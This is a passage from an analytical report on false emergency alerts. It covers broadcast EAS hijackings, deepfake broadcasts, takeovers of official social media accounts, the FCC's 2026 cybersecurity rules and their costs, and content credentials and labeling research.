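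WNMU's staff quickly caught the message and disabled the system. The station's manager said there were "really no complaints", only a couple of calls from viewers wondering what it was about.

The president of Michigan's broadcasters' association linked the break-ins there to default passwords that the stations hadn't changed. Edward Czarnecki, who then worked for Monroe Electronics, which made the equipment, said updated passwords had blocked other attempts in the same few days. Monroe had a reason to blame the stations, but the Michigan association, which represents stations, gave the same explanation.

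The next day the FCC told stations to reset their passwords and to check that no more false alerts were waiting in their equipment. FEMA said nobody had breached the national system.

### How one false alert reaches other stations

The morning after the hoax, the hosts of a radio show in La Crosse, Wisconsin, joked about it and played a recording. The tones in the recording triggered the EAS unit at a local television station, WKBT, which automatically broadcast the zombie warning. Radio World's *Don't Air EAS Tones Unless It's a Real Alert* reports that viewers could also hear the hosts laughing. Hubbuch's *TV zombie-attack warning a false alarm* reports that the radio station was the primary station in the local emergency network, so WKBT's equipment was monitoring it for alerts.

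Nobody had hacked anything in La Crosse. WKBT's unit worked as designed, since the relay's tones carry no signature for it to check.

A larger case followed in 2014, when the syndicated show whose replayed alert cost iHeart $1 million went out to more than 70 stations. Some of them retransmitted the tones, in what the FCC describes as "a multi-state cascade of false EAS alerts" on radio and television.

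Equipment must now check whether an alert is still within its valid period. That check would have stopped the 2014 recording and possibly the La Crosse one, but it does not stop a newly made false alert from a unit that an intruder controls. The harm from a hijacked station therefore depends partly on how many other stations monitor it. The FCC's main argument against exempting small stations from security rules is that one station's weak password can put other stations' audiences at risk.

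### A radiation warning on cable, February 2020

Jablonski's *False emergency alerts sent to Jefferson County cable users* reports that some 3,000 cable customers in Jefferson County, Washington, saw a false emergency message about a radiological incident at about 8:30 p.m. on February 20, 2020. It was presented as a statewide alert, according to KING 5's *False TV alert over 'radiological hazard' concerns Washington emergency officials*.

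Three more messages followed. One suggested that administrators change their passwords, and another mentioned a channel on the video game site Twitch. A viewer told KIRO 7 that the first message "was pretty scary", but that a later one played rap music instead of the usual alert sound.

The county's emergency department and the state's emergency center both confirmed that they hadn't sent the alert, but accounts of its source still conflict. SecureWorld quotes a county update saying that the intruder had hacked the cable boxes in people's homes, not EAS. The FCC's 2026 order describes a break-in to internet-connected EAS equipment, though it cites only local news reports. The FCC's version seems more likely because the county also said that customers watching any channel would have seen the alerts, and reaching every channel is easier from the cable company's equipment than from thousands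 of separate boxes.

The Port Townsend Leader's *Wave false alert remains mystery after residual message airs again* reports that a leftover message from a false alert aired again. The cable company, Wave Broadband, said it was working with "the appropriate authorities", but the sheriff's office, county emergency department and Port Townsend police all said they weren't involved in the investigation.

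### Warnings in 2022, hijackings in 2025 and 2026

On August 1, 2022, FEMA warned that EAS units with outdated software could let an intruder issue alerts over a station's broadcasts. Security researcher Ken Pyle had demonstrated the weakness, and FEMA told stations that a large audience would soon see it at a hacking conference (*Emergency Alert System Vulnerability*, 2022). FEMA's chief engineer for IPAWS called the evidence "compelling" (ABC 7 Chicago, *FEMA warns emergency alert systems could be hacked to transmit fake messages*). MeriTalk (2022) reported no sign that anyone had used the weakness against a real station.

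Four days later, the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Urges Emergency Alert System (EAS) Participants* (2022) urged stations to secure their equipment. The agency had sent them a similar email in April 2020.

Most of the hijackings that followed came through the other weak point, the audio link. The FCC's order cites an earlier warning about that too, a 2016 report about intruders who took over stations' audio streams to broadcast sexually explicit material.

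In November 2025, intruders hijacked a public radio affiliate in Richmond, Virginia, and a sports station in Houston. The Desk, a media news site, reports that in one case they played fake alert tones followed by a racist country song. They also got into equipment carrying a live football game. The stations appeared to have kept the default password and neglected security updates.

Infosecurity Magazine's *FCC Warns of Hackers Hijacking Radio Equipment For False Alerts* describes several affected stations in Texas and Virginia, some of which found out only when listeners called. This is to be expected when the intrusion happens between the studio and the transmitter. A station can detect such an intrusion by keeping a studio receiver tuned to its own broadcast, with an alarm that sounds if the broadcast stops matching the program.

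The FCC issued another warning that month, and attacks continued into 2026. The FCC's order doesn't include a count of the attacks. Stations don't have to report intrusions to the FCC, so the public record probably omits some.

### Deepfakes on hijacked channels

The American hijackers used recordings, text and crude jokes. In other countries, intruders have used AI to imitate a national leader or a newsreader.

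On March 16, 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers put a false surrender message on the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24. A fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his troops to lay down their arms appeared on the channel's website and spread on social media. The face and voice were unconvincing, and Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might appear. Zelensky responded with his own video the same day.

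The fake address by Vladimir Putin on June 5, 2023, was much closer to a false emergency alert. Radio and television stations in Russian regions near Ukraine broadcast a voice like Putin's saying that Ukrainian troops had crossed the border. It announced martial law in three regions and a general mobilization, and told residents to evacuate. Armed groups had crossed into the Belgorod region two weeks before, which made the claim more believable. The Kremlin said that the broadcast was a hack and that Putin had given no such address.

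In December 2023, a report on the war in Gaza, read by an AI-generated newsreader, replaced the programs that people in the United Arab Emirates were watching through streaming set-top boxes. Microsoft attributed the operation to a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

| Case | What the audience got | Reported effect | What undermined it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zombies, 2013 | Alert tones and a voice | A few puzzled calls to one station | Absurd content |
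| Jefferson County, 2020 | A radiation warning | Frightened viewers, calls to the county | Joke messages minutes later |
| Texas and Virginia, 2025 | Alert tones and obscene or racist audio | Complaints, lost programming | The audio itself |
| Zelensky, 2022 | Surrender text, with a fake video online | Wide circulation online | Poor quality, early warning, fast denial |
| Putin, 2023 | A fake address ordering evacuation | Official denials | Kremlin statement |
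| UAE, 2023 | An AI newsreader | Interrupted viewing | It asked viewers to do nothing |

None of the three deepfakes seems to have caused a mass panic. This is only partly reassuring, because nobody has good figures for how many people believed them, and fast denials may have done much to prevent panic.

The comparison also suggests that a message's plausibility matters more than whether AI made it. The radiation warning in Jefferson County was made without AI, but it scared people because it was the kind of message EAS might carry. The intruder then spoiled the effect with jokes. In Texas and Virginia, the intruders lost any credibility the tones had given them as soon as the song started.

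An imitated voice adds most to a fake alert's credibility when the audience knows the real voice, as with a president. It adds much less to a fake local chemical warning, because few people in Toledo would recognize the voice of the official on duty, and many genuine alerts already use a computer-generated voice.

### How many stations were exposed

Two counts give some idea of how much neglect there was.

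The FCC reported in 2024 that about 23% of EAS units in the October 2023 nationwide test either ran outdated software or were models that no longer got regular updates. The share of stations affected may differ, because some broadcasters and cable companies have several units. *Nationwide EAS Test Runs Without Major Hiccups* (Langan, 2026) reports that another nationwide test, on November 17, 2026, went smoothly. That doesn't show how many units are up to date, because a unit with old software can still pass a test.

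The other count comes from REC Networks, which advocates for small radio stations. In 2022 it found 730 servers where anyone on the internet could reach the login page of an EAS unit, though a strong password may still keep intruders out. That equals just under 3% of the roughly 25,600 broadcasters and cable systems that the FCC counted that year. REC Networks looked at only one manufacturer's equipment, so the full number was probably higher.

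### The FCC's three rules

Coats (2026), in *After Cyber Attacks, FCC Mandates EAS Security for Radio*, calls the rules of June 2026 the first mandatory cybersecurity standards for EAS. All three commissioners voted for them, according to REC Networks, in *FCC adopts new cybersecurity rules for EAS and other broadcast equipment*. The rules require the following of every station and cable or satellite provider that takes part in EAS:

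1. It must change default passwords before using equipment on the air. New passwords need at least 15 characters, with no dictionary words and no reuse elsewhere, and the station must replace any password it believes has leaked. A different login method, such as a one-time code or a cryptographic key, is acceptable if it is reasonably secure.
2. It must promptly test and install the security updates that manufacturers issue.
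3. It must put the equipment behind a firewall, or separate it from other networks in a comparable way, so that only authorized people and devices can manage it remotely.

The rules apply to EAS units, studio-to-transmitter links and any remotely managed equipment that routes, processes or inserts content into the program. NCTA, the cable association, wanted to limit them to EAS units, but the FCC refused. The 2025 attacks support that decision, because the intruders used equipment that a rule for EAS units alone would not have covered.

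Stations had 60 days to comply with the rules, which were published on July 31, 2026, and have been in force since September 29 (Federal Register, 2026). A week before the deadline, the FCC posted answers to common questions (Radio World, *FCC Posts FAQ About the New Cybersecurity Rules*, 2026). *FCC Answers FAQ On EAS Cybersecurity Changes* (Hormell, 2026) reports that these answers narrowed the range of equipment the password rule covers.

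The FCC defended the short period by arguing that changing a password takes minutes and that it had for years asked stations to take these steps. Setting up a firewall is harder. A small station with a distant transmitter may have nobody who can do it, and a badly configured firewall could lock out the engineer who has to fix the transmitter during a storm.

A faulty update could also stop a unit from airing real warnings. The FCC lets stations test an update first, provided they start promptly and finish in a time consistent with industry practice. It set no number of days, which leaves time for careful testing but also gives careless stations an excuse to delay.

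The update rule also leaves a gap, because some units no longer get updates and the FCC decided against requiring stations to replace equipment at the end of its life. An unsupported unit can therefore stay on the air if it has a good password and sits behind a firewall. The 23% figure that the FCC uses to justify the rule combines these units with units whose owners hadn't installed updates, so nobody outside the FCC can tell from it how much of the problem the rule will fix.

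### Why the FCC dropped its 2022 plan

The three 2026 rules are what remains of a much larger proposal from October 2022. It would have required broadcasters and participating phone companies to write a cybersecurity risk management plan and certify every year that they had one. Each plan would have covered the three measures that became rules, as well as multi-factor login, replacing equipment at the end of its life, and wiping or encrypting data before getting rid of old devices. Broadcasters would also have had to report break-ins to the FCC.

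The strongest objection was cost. The FCC had estimated that each broadcaster would need ten hours a year to write, update and certify a plan, for a total of $21 million. National Public Radio thought the estimate was too low "by a factor of 10 or more". The National Television Association estimated that an initial security assessment would cost $10,000 per station, with about $2,000 a year after that. Initial assessments for all 25,644 entities in the FCC's 2022 count would have cost $256 million, about 12 times the FCC's estimate. That figure is too high, because large companies already have such plans, but the FCC conceded that its own estimate excluded the cost of carrying out the plans.

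Broadcasters also feared being punished for attacks against them. The proposal required "sufficient" security controls, and a regulator could easily conclude after a break-in that a station's controls had been insufficient. With a more specific rule, such as a minimum password length, a station can show that it complied.

By contrast, the Center for Internet Security argued that requiring a recognized security framework would be narrowly tailored and minimally intrusive. The security company CrowdStrike wanted specific controls more advanced than those the FCC chose. APCO asked the FCC to consider making stations replace outdated equipment promptly.

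The FCC was probably right to drop the written plans. A station that hasn't changed a default password in years is unlikely to become safer by paying a consultant to write one. Dropping the reports of break-ins is harder to defend, because without them the FCC won't know whether hijackings become rarer under the new rules. The FCC dropped them because CISA was already writing a reporting rule for critical infrastructure and the two sets of reports would overlap. But CISA's reports can replace the FCC's only if CISA's rule covers small stations and CISA shares what it learns.

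Some critics of the 2026 rules think even three requirements are too many. Massachusetts Broadcasters Association's *NASBA, NAB to host FCC EAS cybersecurity webinar Sept. 1* (2026) warned that compliance "may be complex and costly for some stations", and Mishkind relays complaints that many smaller stations have no real IT staff. According to the Michigan Association of Broadcasters, the FCC's answer is that small stations are the most vulnerable because they are the least likely to have good security. Both points are true, and together they are a reason to help small stations rather than exempt them.

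Winslow (2026) reports in *FCC Adopts New Cybersecurity Requirements for Alerting Systems* that NAB applauded the new rules. NAB had earlier argued that the FCC should contact the lagging stations instead of regulating everyone. The FCC replied that checking thousands of stations one by one was impractical and that years of general warnings hadn't worked.

Phone calls to individual stations would reach some owners who don't read public notices. REC Networks, a small organization, found 730 exposed login pages without any help from the FCC. At the labor cost the FCC uses in its own estimate, hour-long calls about all of them would cost about $74,000, which the FCC could afford in addition to a rule. Aaron Read, a radio engineer, told the FCC that many owners either don't know about the risk or don't care, and are betting that the FCC will never enforce anything. With no annual certification,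 the FCC may find out that a station ignored the rules only after someone has hijacked it.

Manufacturers could also do more. Digital Alert Systems suggested that the industry ship equipment with secure settings by default. The FCC agreed that this would be good but put the main responsibility on stations. That seems to miss an easy way to make new equipment safer, because a unit that won't go on the air until someone replaces the default password is protected even if its owner is careless. Such units would take many years to replace the old ones, so the password rule would still be necessary.

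### What the rules cost

The FCC estimates the cost at $26 million a year, all of it staff time. The calculation goes like this:

- 25,800 entities × 10 hours each = 258,000 hours
- 258,000 hours × $65 an hour = $16.8 million
- $16.8 million × 1.07 for wage inflation = $17.9 million
- $17.9 million × 1.46 for benefits such as health insurance = $26.2 million

That is about $102 per hour of work and $1,015 per entity. The inflation adjustment looks slightly too large, because the FCC dates the wage to May 2025 but measures wage growth from May 2024. Leaving it out would only lower the total to $24.5 million.

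The ten-hour estimate matters much more. The FCC used the same number in 2022 for a different task, writing and certifying the risk plans, and offers little evidence for it now. It also applies the number to everyone, although NAB says many stations already take some or all of these steps. The next table varies both assumptions but keeps the FCC's hourly cost. The one-quarter share in the table is hypothetical, chosen to be close to the 23% of units that were outdated or unsupported.

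| Who has work to do | Hours each | Cost per entity | National total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (the FCC's estimate) | 10 | $1,015 | $26.2 million |
| A quarter of entities | 10 | $1,015 | $6.5 million |
| A quarter of entities | 40 | $4,062 | $26.2 million |
| Everyone | 40 | $4,062 | $104.8 million |

The first and third rows have the same total, but they differ greatly for a volunteer-run station that has to find $4,000. No row includes the price of a firewall or of replacing an old unit.

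The FCC argues that the benefits of the rules exceed their $26 million cost, since the rules would pay for themselves if they prevented a disruption of even 0.00009% of GDP. The same would be true of any rule that costs $26 million, so the comparison doesn't show whether these rules are worth having.

If each person who gets a false alert loses $2, as in the earlier example, the rules would have to prevent false alerts to 13 million people a year to cover their $26 million cost. The Jefferson County alert went to 3,000 people. If only a quarter of entities have ten hours of work to do, the figure drops to about 3.3 million people a year, which is still far more than the known American hijackings seem to have alarmed.

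So the case for the rules depends on something that hasn't happened yet in the United States, such as a believable evacuation order on a big-city station that others relay. At the lower cost, preventing one false alert every ten years that would have done $65 million of damage would be enough to justify the rules. The calculation also leaves out real warnings that never air because an intruder has disabled the equipment, and the benefit to stations of not having their programming hijacked. With those included, $1,000 a year for a station looks like reasonable insurance. At $4,000 the case is less clear for the smallest stations, but state broadcasters' associations could lower the cost by paying one engineer to set up firewalls for many of them.

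## Protecting official accounts and proving a statement is real

When Ukraine's Air Alert app sent out false warnings in November 2026, the Air Force denied them on Telegram within 15 minutes. The denial was useful because people trusted that the channel belonged to the Air Force and that nobody else was writing the posts. Emergency agencies in many countries rely on social media accounts in the same way.

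An intruder who takes over an official account can post a false warning or deny a true one. Stronger logins keep intruders out, but they don't stop someone from publishing a convincing fake video of a disaster elsewhere, so the public also needs a way to tell which statements are official.

### Takeovers of genuine accounts

At 1:07 p.m. on April 23, 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to claim falsely that two explosions had hit the White House and left President Barack Obama hurt. The post followed phishing attempts on the news agency's network, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). Users retweeted it about 4,000 times in less than a minute. The Dow Jones index fell about 143 points, or 1%, and KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, briefly lost $136.5 billion in value.

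The Associated Press (2013) issued a denial at 1:12, and prices recovered within minutes. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* points out that the false report had never appeared on the agency's news wire, so anyone who checked the wire would have noticed the mismatch. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014) suggests that investors skipped this check because of the agency's reputation and its verified badge. That's plausible, but the paper doesn't test it and uses the episode to motivate a mathematical model.

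In July 2020, intruders broke into Twitter's systems. Posing as the company's IT department, they phoned employees and persuaded four to hand over their login details, according to *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release* (Cooley, 2020), a summary of findings by New York's financial regulator. They targeted 130 accounts and changed the passwords of 45, by SecurityWeek's count. They then posted requests for bitcoin in the names of Obama, Elon Musk and others, and victims lost over $118,000. The regulator found that Twitter had weak access controls and no chief information security officer. Account owners could have done little to stop the intruders, who used the company's internal tools.

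Twitter's response to the scam disrupted public warnings more than the scam itself. The company temporarily restricted verified accounts, including those of weather offices. WGLT's *Twitter Hack Response Takes Out Weather Service Account During Tornado Scare* reports that the National Weather Service office in Lincoln, Illinois, posted no tweets of its own between 4:49 and 7:38 p.m., while tornado warnings were in force in its area. The office still retweeted another Weather Service account, and its website and Facebook page kept working. According to Fox News, a meteorologist in Atlanta explained the problem from a personal, unverified account and sent people to the forecast website. Readers would have had difficulty telling that message from a fake, since a hoaxer could have written much the same thing with a different link.

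**The SEC's account, January 2024.** The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, has published the most detailed official account of a takeover. At 4:11 p.m. on January 9, an intruder used its account on X, formerly Twitter, to announce that the agency had approved exchange-traded funds holding bitcoin. Users reposted the message more than 26,000 times. The SEC (2024) gives this timeline:

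- At 4:26, staff posted a denial from the account of the agency's chair, Gary Gensler.
- At 4:42, after deleting the false post, they posted a second denial from the SEC's own account.
- Between 4:40 and 5:30, the intruder lost access.

Bitcoin rose from about $46,730 to just under $48,000, then fell to around $45,200 after the denial, according to Fortune (2025). The false news was easy to believe, since the SEC approved the funds the next day.

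The intruders had tricked a phone company into moving the number linked to the account to a SIM card they controlled, which let them reset the password. X would normally have asked for a second login check, but SEC staff had asked X to turn that off in July 2023, when they were having trouble getting into the account, and nobody turned it back on until after the attack. According to the Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account*, a court sentenced one of the conspirators to 14 months in prison.

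Text-message login codes might have failed too, because they would have gone to the stolen number. Two senators urged the SEC's inspector general to examine the agency's use of "phishing-resistant" logins in particular, according to *Wyden, Lummis Urge Investigation into Hack of SEC Social Media Account*, from Senator Wyden's office. A physical security key is the usual example of such a login.

At 11:36 a.m. on June 25, 2026, the hacked X account of the fire department in Sacramento, California, reported a suspected terrorist attack with mass casualties near Levi's Stadium, which was due to host a World Cup soccer match that evening. The post said that organizers had moved the match to Los Angeles, and it included a 42-second video of firefighters hosing burning buildings. It stayed up for several seconds, according to The Sacramento Bee's *Sacramento, CA, Fire Official Confirms X Account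 Hacked* (2026). The department tried to delete it but found it already gone, and its spokesman guessed that X had removed it automatically.

It's lucky that the post vanished so fast, because it was much better designed than the radio hijackings in Texas and Virginia. It named a real event on the right day, used fire department vocabulary and included footage. The spokesman said it was the department's second hack in two months, so whatever it did after the first one was not enough.

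These attempts are small compared with one in September 2026, when criminals tried to abuse X's password recovery process to target hundreds of thousands of users (Williams, 2026, *DOJ, X hunt hackers targeting hundreds of thousands of users*). X disrupted the attack, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Cyberattack targets hundreds of thousands of X users, DOJ investigates*.

### Fakes that never touch an official account

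On May 22, 2023, an image of black smoke beside an office building spread on Twitter with the claim that it showed an explosion near the Pentagon. Two tweets sent at 10:09 a.m. drew over half a million views within a few hours, according to Business Today (2023). One account that shared the image had a verified badge and a name that falsely suggested a link to Bloomberg News. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, repeated the claim to more than three million followers, and India's Republic TV aired the image before retracting it, according to NBC Palm Springs (2023).

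According to PolitiFact, local authorities debunked the report within 20 minutes. The S&P 500 had meanwhile dropped about 0.3% and recovered. Gold and US government bonds also rose briefly, as they often do when investors are frightened (Marcelo, 2023, *Fake Image of Pentagon Explosion Briefly Sends Jitters Through Stock Market*). Snopes says only that the image "may have" caused the dip. That caution is justified, since shares often move by 0.3% for no obvious reason, whereas the 2013 fall was about three times as large and immediately followed the tweet.

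The image also had obvious flaws. The digital forensics expert Hany Farid pointed out that the fence was irregular and the grass blended into the concrete. People can no longer count on finding such mistakes.

Fake videos of Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica on October 28, 2025, drew millions of views on X, TikTok and Instagram, according to PBS (2025). AFP found dozens of them, most with the watermark of OpenAI's video generator Sora. The Standard's *AI generated fakes proliferate as Hurricane Melissa nears Jamaica* describes clips of people with strong Jamaican accents partying, swimming and jet skiing as the storm approached. These were probably more dangerous than the most dramatic clips, because they could have persuaded viewers that there was no need to take shelter. A Jamaican minister, Dana Morris Dixon, urged people to "please listen to the official channels", according to KSL's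 *Phony AI-generated videos of Hurricane Melissa flood social media sites*.

Corrections were slow and patchy. TikTok had removed at least two dozen fake videos by the time The Weather Network published *Fake AI storm images overwhelm feeds, burying real Hurricane Melissa updates*. An image of a wrecked waterfront hospital drew tens of thousands of shares and likes on X before a user-written note identified it as AI-generated, according to the Miami Herald. The New Zealand Herald used the image in a news story and later removed it. A fake like this could send relief supplies to the wrong place, especially since the extent of the real damage was still unknown a day after landfall, according to EBU Spotlight's *Deluge of AI-generated and old content masks true impact of Hurricane Melissa*.

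| Case | Reach | First official denial | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, 2013 | About 4,000 retweets in under a minute | 5 minutes | Dow down about 1%, then recovered |
| SEC, 2024 | Over 26,000 reposts | 15 minutes | Bitcoin up over $1,000, then down over $2,000 |
| Sacramento, 2026 | Online for several seconds | Same day | None reported |
| Pentagon image, 2023 | Over 500,000 views | Within 20 minutes | S&P 500 down 0.3%, perhaps because of the image |
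| Hurricane Melissa, 2025 | Millions of views | No single denial | Nobody measured it |

The measured effects are all in financial markets because prices there are recorded every second. Nobody similarly records who decides not to evacuate, so we can't infer much from the missing figure for Melissa about how much harm the videos did. Grist's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026) reports that rumors and conspiracy theories are spreading too fast for emergency managers to keep up and are slowing disaster relief.

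Forgers now imitate warnings as well as disasters. Lead Stories' *Storm Of Made-Up Severe Weather Posts Floods Timelines* (2026) describes viral AI videos from September 2026 that each presented an alarming weather alert for one state. But many misleading posts need no AI, so a method that only detects AI would miss them. Borkotoky's *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake* (2026) reports that after floods and mudslides killed at least 616 people in Nepal on August 26, 2026, the first video falsely presented as footage of the disaster was online by lunchtime. 千龙网's *AI合成、旧视频拼接！这些灾害新闻全是假的* (2026) debunked five disaster rumors in China in July 2026, and only one involved AI. A man in Nanjing had used it to make a photo of an electronics shop look wrecked by a typhoon, and police penalized him. Another rumor used old flood footage from a different place.

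### How content credentials work

Content credentials take the opposite approach. They let the maker of a genuine picture or video attach a signed record of where it came from. The technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group founded in 2021 whose first members included Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. If a fire department filmed a chemical cloud like Toledo's, the process would go like this:

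1. The camera app writes a set of statements about the file, such as the time, the device and whether AI generated any of it.
2. The app computes a fingerprint of the video and of each statement, with the same kind of hash function that protects a CAP alert.
3. It signs the list of fingerprints with a private key and attaches a certificate that names the key's holder. The whole record then travels inside the video file.
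4. If an editor trims the video in compatible software, the software adds another signed record that refers back to the original.
5. A viewer's app or a verification website then checks the signatures, certificates and fingerprints, much as a station does with a CAP alert.

A viewer can then see who signed the file, when, and with what tools, along with any edits the software recorded. The name on the certificate matters most, because the public would learn much more from a fire department's signature than from a phone manufacturer's, which shows only that a certain model of phone recorded the scene.

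A signed provenance record doesn't show that a caption is true. A signed date from three years ago would expose old flood footage reposted as new, but most old footage carries no record. Signing can also go wrong. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a photographer showed that it could sign a picture it had not taken.

Most problems with signed records arise after publication. Social media platforms usually shrink and recompress uploaded files, and the new copy may leave out the record. Even if the record survived, its fingerprints would not match the altered file unless the platform added a signed entry for its changes. A screenshot does not include the record. One remedy is to keep a copy of the record in an online database and hide a watermark in the picture that links to it, but the platform or the viewer still has to look it up.

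In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with content credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in a description that they had to open.

Simpler labels get lost the same way. Full Fact's *Video appearing to show Hurricane Melissa from above is AI* traced a viral clip to a TikTok post of October 26 whose caption said "This is not real". Elmas (2025), in *AI videos, old storm footage mislabelled as 'Hurricane Melissa' online*, found a video circulating on Facebook as real, although its TikTok post had labeled it as AI-generated. Neither maker was trying to deceive anyone, but the labels didn't help people who saw the copies.

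### Watermarks, badges and official websites

A watermark is a mark in the picture or sound. It can be visible, like Sora's logo, or hidden in a pattern that software can detect, like Google's SynthID. A hidden mark can survive the recompression that removes a signed record, but a watermark shows only that a particular company's AI tool produced or altered the file. Forgers can use a tool that adds no mark, and some people cropped or blurred the visible marks in the Melissa videos, so a missing watermark isn't evidence that a video is real. An accurate official video may also carry a watermark if the agency used AI to translate the warning or read it aloud.

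Platform badges help people spot lookalike accounts but don't prevent takeovers. The Associated Press account had a badge when intruders posted from it. Badges also mean less when a platform sells them. Scientific American's *Twitter Chaos Endangers Public Safety, Emergency Managers Warn* describes an account with the Weather Service's name, logo and a blue check mark that appeared after Twitter changed its rules in 2022. Only its profile revealed that it was a parody. X now has a separate label for government accounts, and Arlington's fire department used an account with that label to deny reports of an explosion at the Pentagon. This label is better than a paid badge if people know the difference during an emergency.

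An agency can also publish every important statement on its own website first and use social media only to repeat it. The SEC says it works this way, and anyone who checked its website could have seen that the bitcoin announcement was false. Checking the website would also have helped while the chair's account was contradicting the agency's, because a reader can't tell from two conflicting posts which account an intruder is using. In the United States, only government bodies can register addresses ending in .gov, so a lookalike site is easier to spot than a lookalike account.

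The weakness is that someone has to update the website before posting anywhere else. *2026 winter storm guidance for U.S. government websites and social media* (2026) directed federal agencies to one FEMA page and one USA.gov page for the storm, and to a list of accounts to share. It noted that staff were still adding content to the USA.gov page.

| Method | What it can show | How it fails | Who uses it |
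|---|---|---|---|
| Content credentials | Who signed a file and how it changed | Platforms and screenshots strip them | Google's Pixel 10 phones, some professional cameras; LinkedIn and TikTok read them |
| Watermark | That a certain AI tool made or changed the file | Some tools add none, and users can crop visible ones | Google; OpenAI for Sora |
| Platform badge | Who owns the account | It stays on a hijacked account, and some are for sale | X labels government accounts separately |
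| Website first | That the agency published the statement | The site may be slow, out of date or hacked | SEC, FEMA, USA.gov |

Governments have mostly told AI companies and platforms to mark synthetic media and have done less to sign their own media. Since September 2025, China has required AI-generated content to carry visible labels and hidden labels in the file. The EU's AI Act requires AI companies to mark their output in a form that software can detect. Under a 2025 California law, large platforms must show users the origin data in a file from January 2027 and may not knowingly strip it. That would prevent the most common cause of lost credentials, at least on those platforms. The American, British, Canadian and Australian cybersecurity agencies jointly recommended content credentials in January 2025, but few emergency agencies, if any, routinely sign their photos and videos.

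Familiar products can also undermine all these cues. In July 2026, Google launched an experimental image generation tool in Google Earth and withdrew it within a day. Press tests showed how misleading scenes could circulate from a map people already trusted, according to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026).

### Do labels change what people believe?

Information about where media came from does affect whether people believe it, but sometimes in the wrong direction. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng and colleagues (2023) showed 595 people in the United States and Britain social media posts with and without this information. It made people more doubtful of deceptive pictures, especially when it revealed that someone had combined several images. But when the record was incomplete or invalid, some participants also stopped believing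 honest pictures. They confused whether the record was sound with whether the picture was truthful.

That finding matters in emergencies because platforms often damage records. A "credentials invalid" warning on a real video of a gas cloud could lead people at risk to distrust the video, even if the only fault was that an app had resized the file.

Labels on some posts also affect how people judge the rest. Pennycook and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, tested fact-check warnings on news headlines with 5,271 people. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the false headlines that carried them, but people who saw warnings rated the unlabeled false headlines as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. In a follow-up about sharing, adding "verified" marks to some true headlines removed the effect. This suggests that labeling some AI-generated fakes of disaster videos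 will make the unlabeled fakes slightly more convincing, unless genuine official material is marked too.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, found in a study of nearly 5,000 people that labeling headlines as AI-generated lowered belief in them, whether they were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline false. Participants tended to assume that AI had done all the work. An agency that uses AI to translate an evacuation order should therefore describe its role specifically, such as "translated by software and checked by staff", because "made with AI" alone could lead readers to doubt the order.

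None of the three experiments involved an emergency. People deciding whether to leave home may look more closely than people rating headlines for a small payment, or they may not look at all.

Whether people should distrust unsigned pictures depends on how many genuine ones are signed. Suppose that 1,000 pictures circulate after a flood, that 200 of them are fake, and that no fake carries a valid signature.

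| Genuine pictures with a signature | Unsigned genuine pictures | Chance that an unsigned picture is fake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 in 1,000, or 20% |
| 5% | 760 | 200 in 960, or 21% |
| 50% | 400 | 200 in 600, or 33% |
| 95% | 40 | 200 in 240, or 83% |

When only 5% of genuine pictures are signed, a missing signature is almost no evidence that a picture is fake. Telling the public to ignore unsigned pictures would mean discarding 760 genuine ones, including nearly everything that residents had filmed on older phones. The rule makes more sense for a single agency. If a fire department signed every video it published, people could reasonably doubt an unsigned one that claimed to come from it, as long as their copy hadn't lost its signature. Until platforms reliably preserve signatures, it would be safer for the department to post the original on its website and tell people to compare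 other copies with it.

### Running an official account

The known takeovers suggest some precautions, none of them expensive.

Official accounts should require a physical security key or an authenticator app at login, and the agency should remove any phone number that can reset the password. Someone should check every few months that two-factor authentication is still on. SEC staff switched it off because of an access problem, then forgot to turn it back on for about six months. A spare key might have let them keep it on, and alert consoles need spare keys too.

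Only a few people should be able to post, each with their own login where the platform allows it, so that the agency can remove one person's access without locking everyone out. The agency also has to revoke access for former staff and old scheduling software, because an attacker could post through any account or app that still has permission. Limiting access slows posting at night and during staff absences. Three or four trained people on a rota is a reasonable compromise for a city, though a rural county may have only two.

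None of this would have helped in July 2020, when the intruders were inside Twitter. In such a case an agency needs a contact at the platform, arranged in advance, who can freeze or restore an account quickly. Sacramento's department was lucky that the post disappeared without its help. Emergency agencies should also ask how the platform treats them when it restricts accounts in bulk. Twitter's lock in 2020 silenced weather offices that nobody had hacked, and in April 2023 a new limit on automated tweets kept some offices from posting all their warnings until the company lifted it.

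Such contacts have become politically awkward in the United States. FEMA hired ZeroFox to monitor social media and at first allowed it to help get posts taken down. After Republicans in Congress accused platforms of censoring conservatives under federal pressure, FEMA told the company to stop requesting removals and ended the contract in April 2025, according to Carrier Management (2025). An agency can avoid most of that dispute by limiting the agreement to takeovers of its own accounts and accounts that impersonate it. Asking X to return a stolen fire department account, for example, doesn't require anyone to judge whether a citizen's opinion is true.

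The agency also needs a second official channel that can confirm or deny a statement if an intruder takes over the first. The SEC's use of its chair's account worked, but both accounts were on X, and a platform-wide lock like Twitter's in 2020 could have blocked both. A website and an account with a different company make a better pair, provided that they don't share a password or phone number, or depend on a single employee who may be unavailable. The website should list every official account, and each account should link back to the list, so that people can find the second channel before they need it.

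## Withdrawing a false alert and keeping public trust

A second official channel lets an agency deny a false warning, but many of the people whose phones sounded will never look at it. Withdrawing an alert properly takes six steps:

1. Notice that a false alert has gone out.
2. Stop the systems from sending it to more people.
3. Send a correction over the channel that carried the alert.
4. Confirm the correction on other channels.
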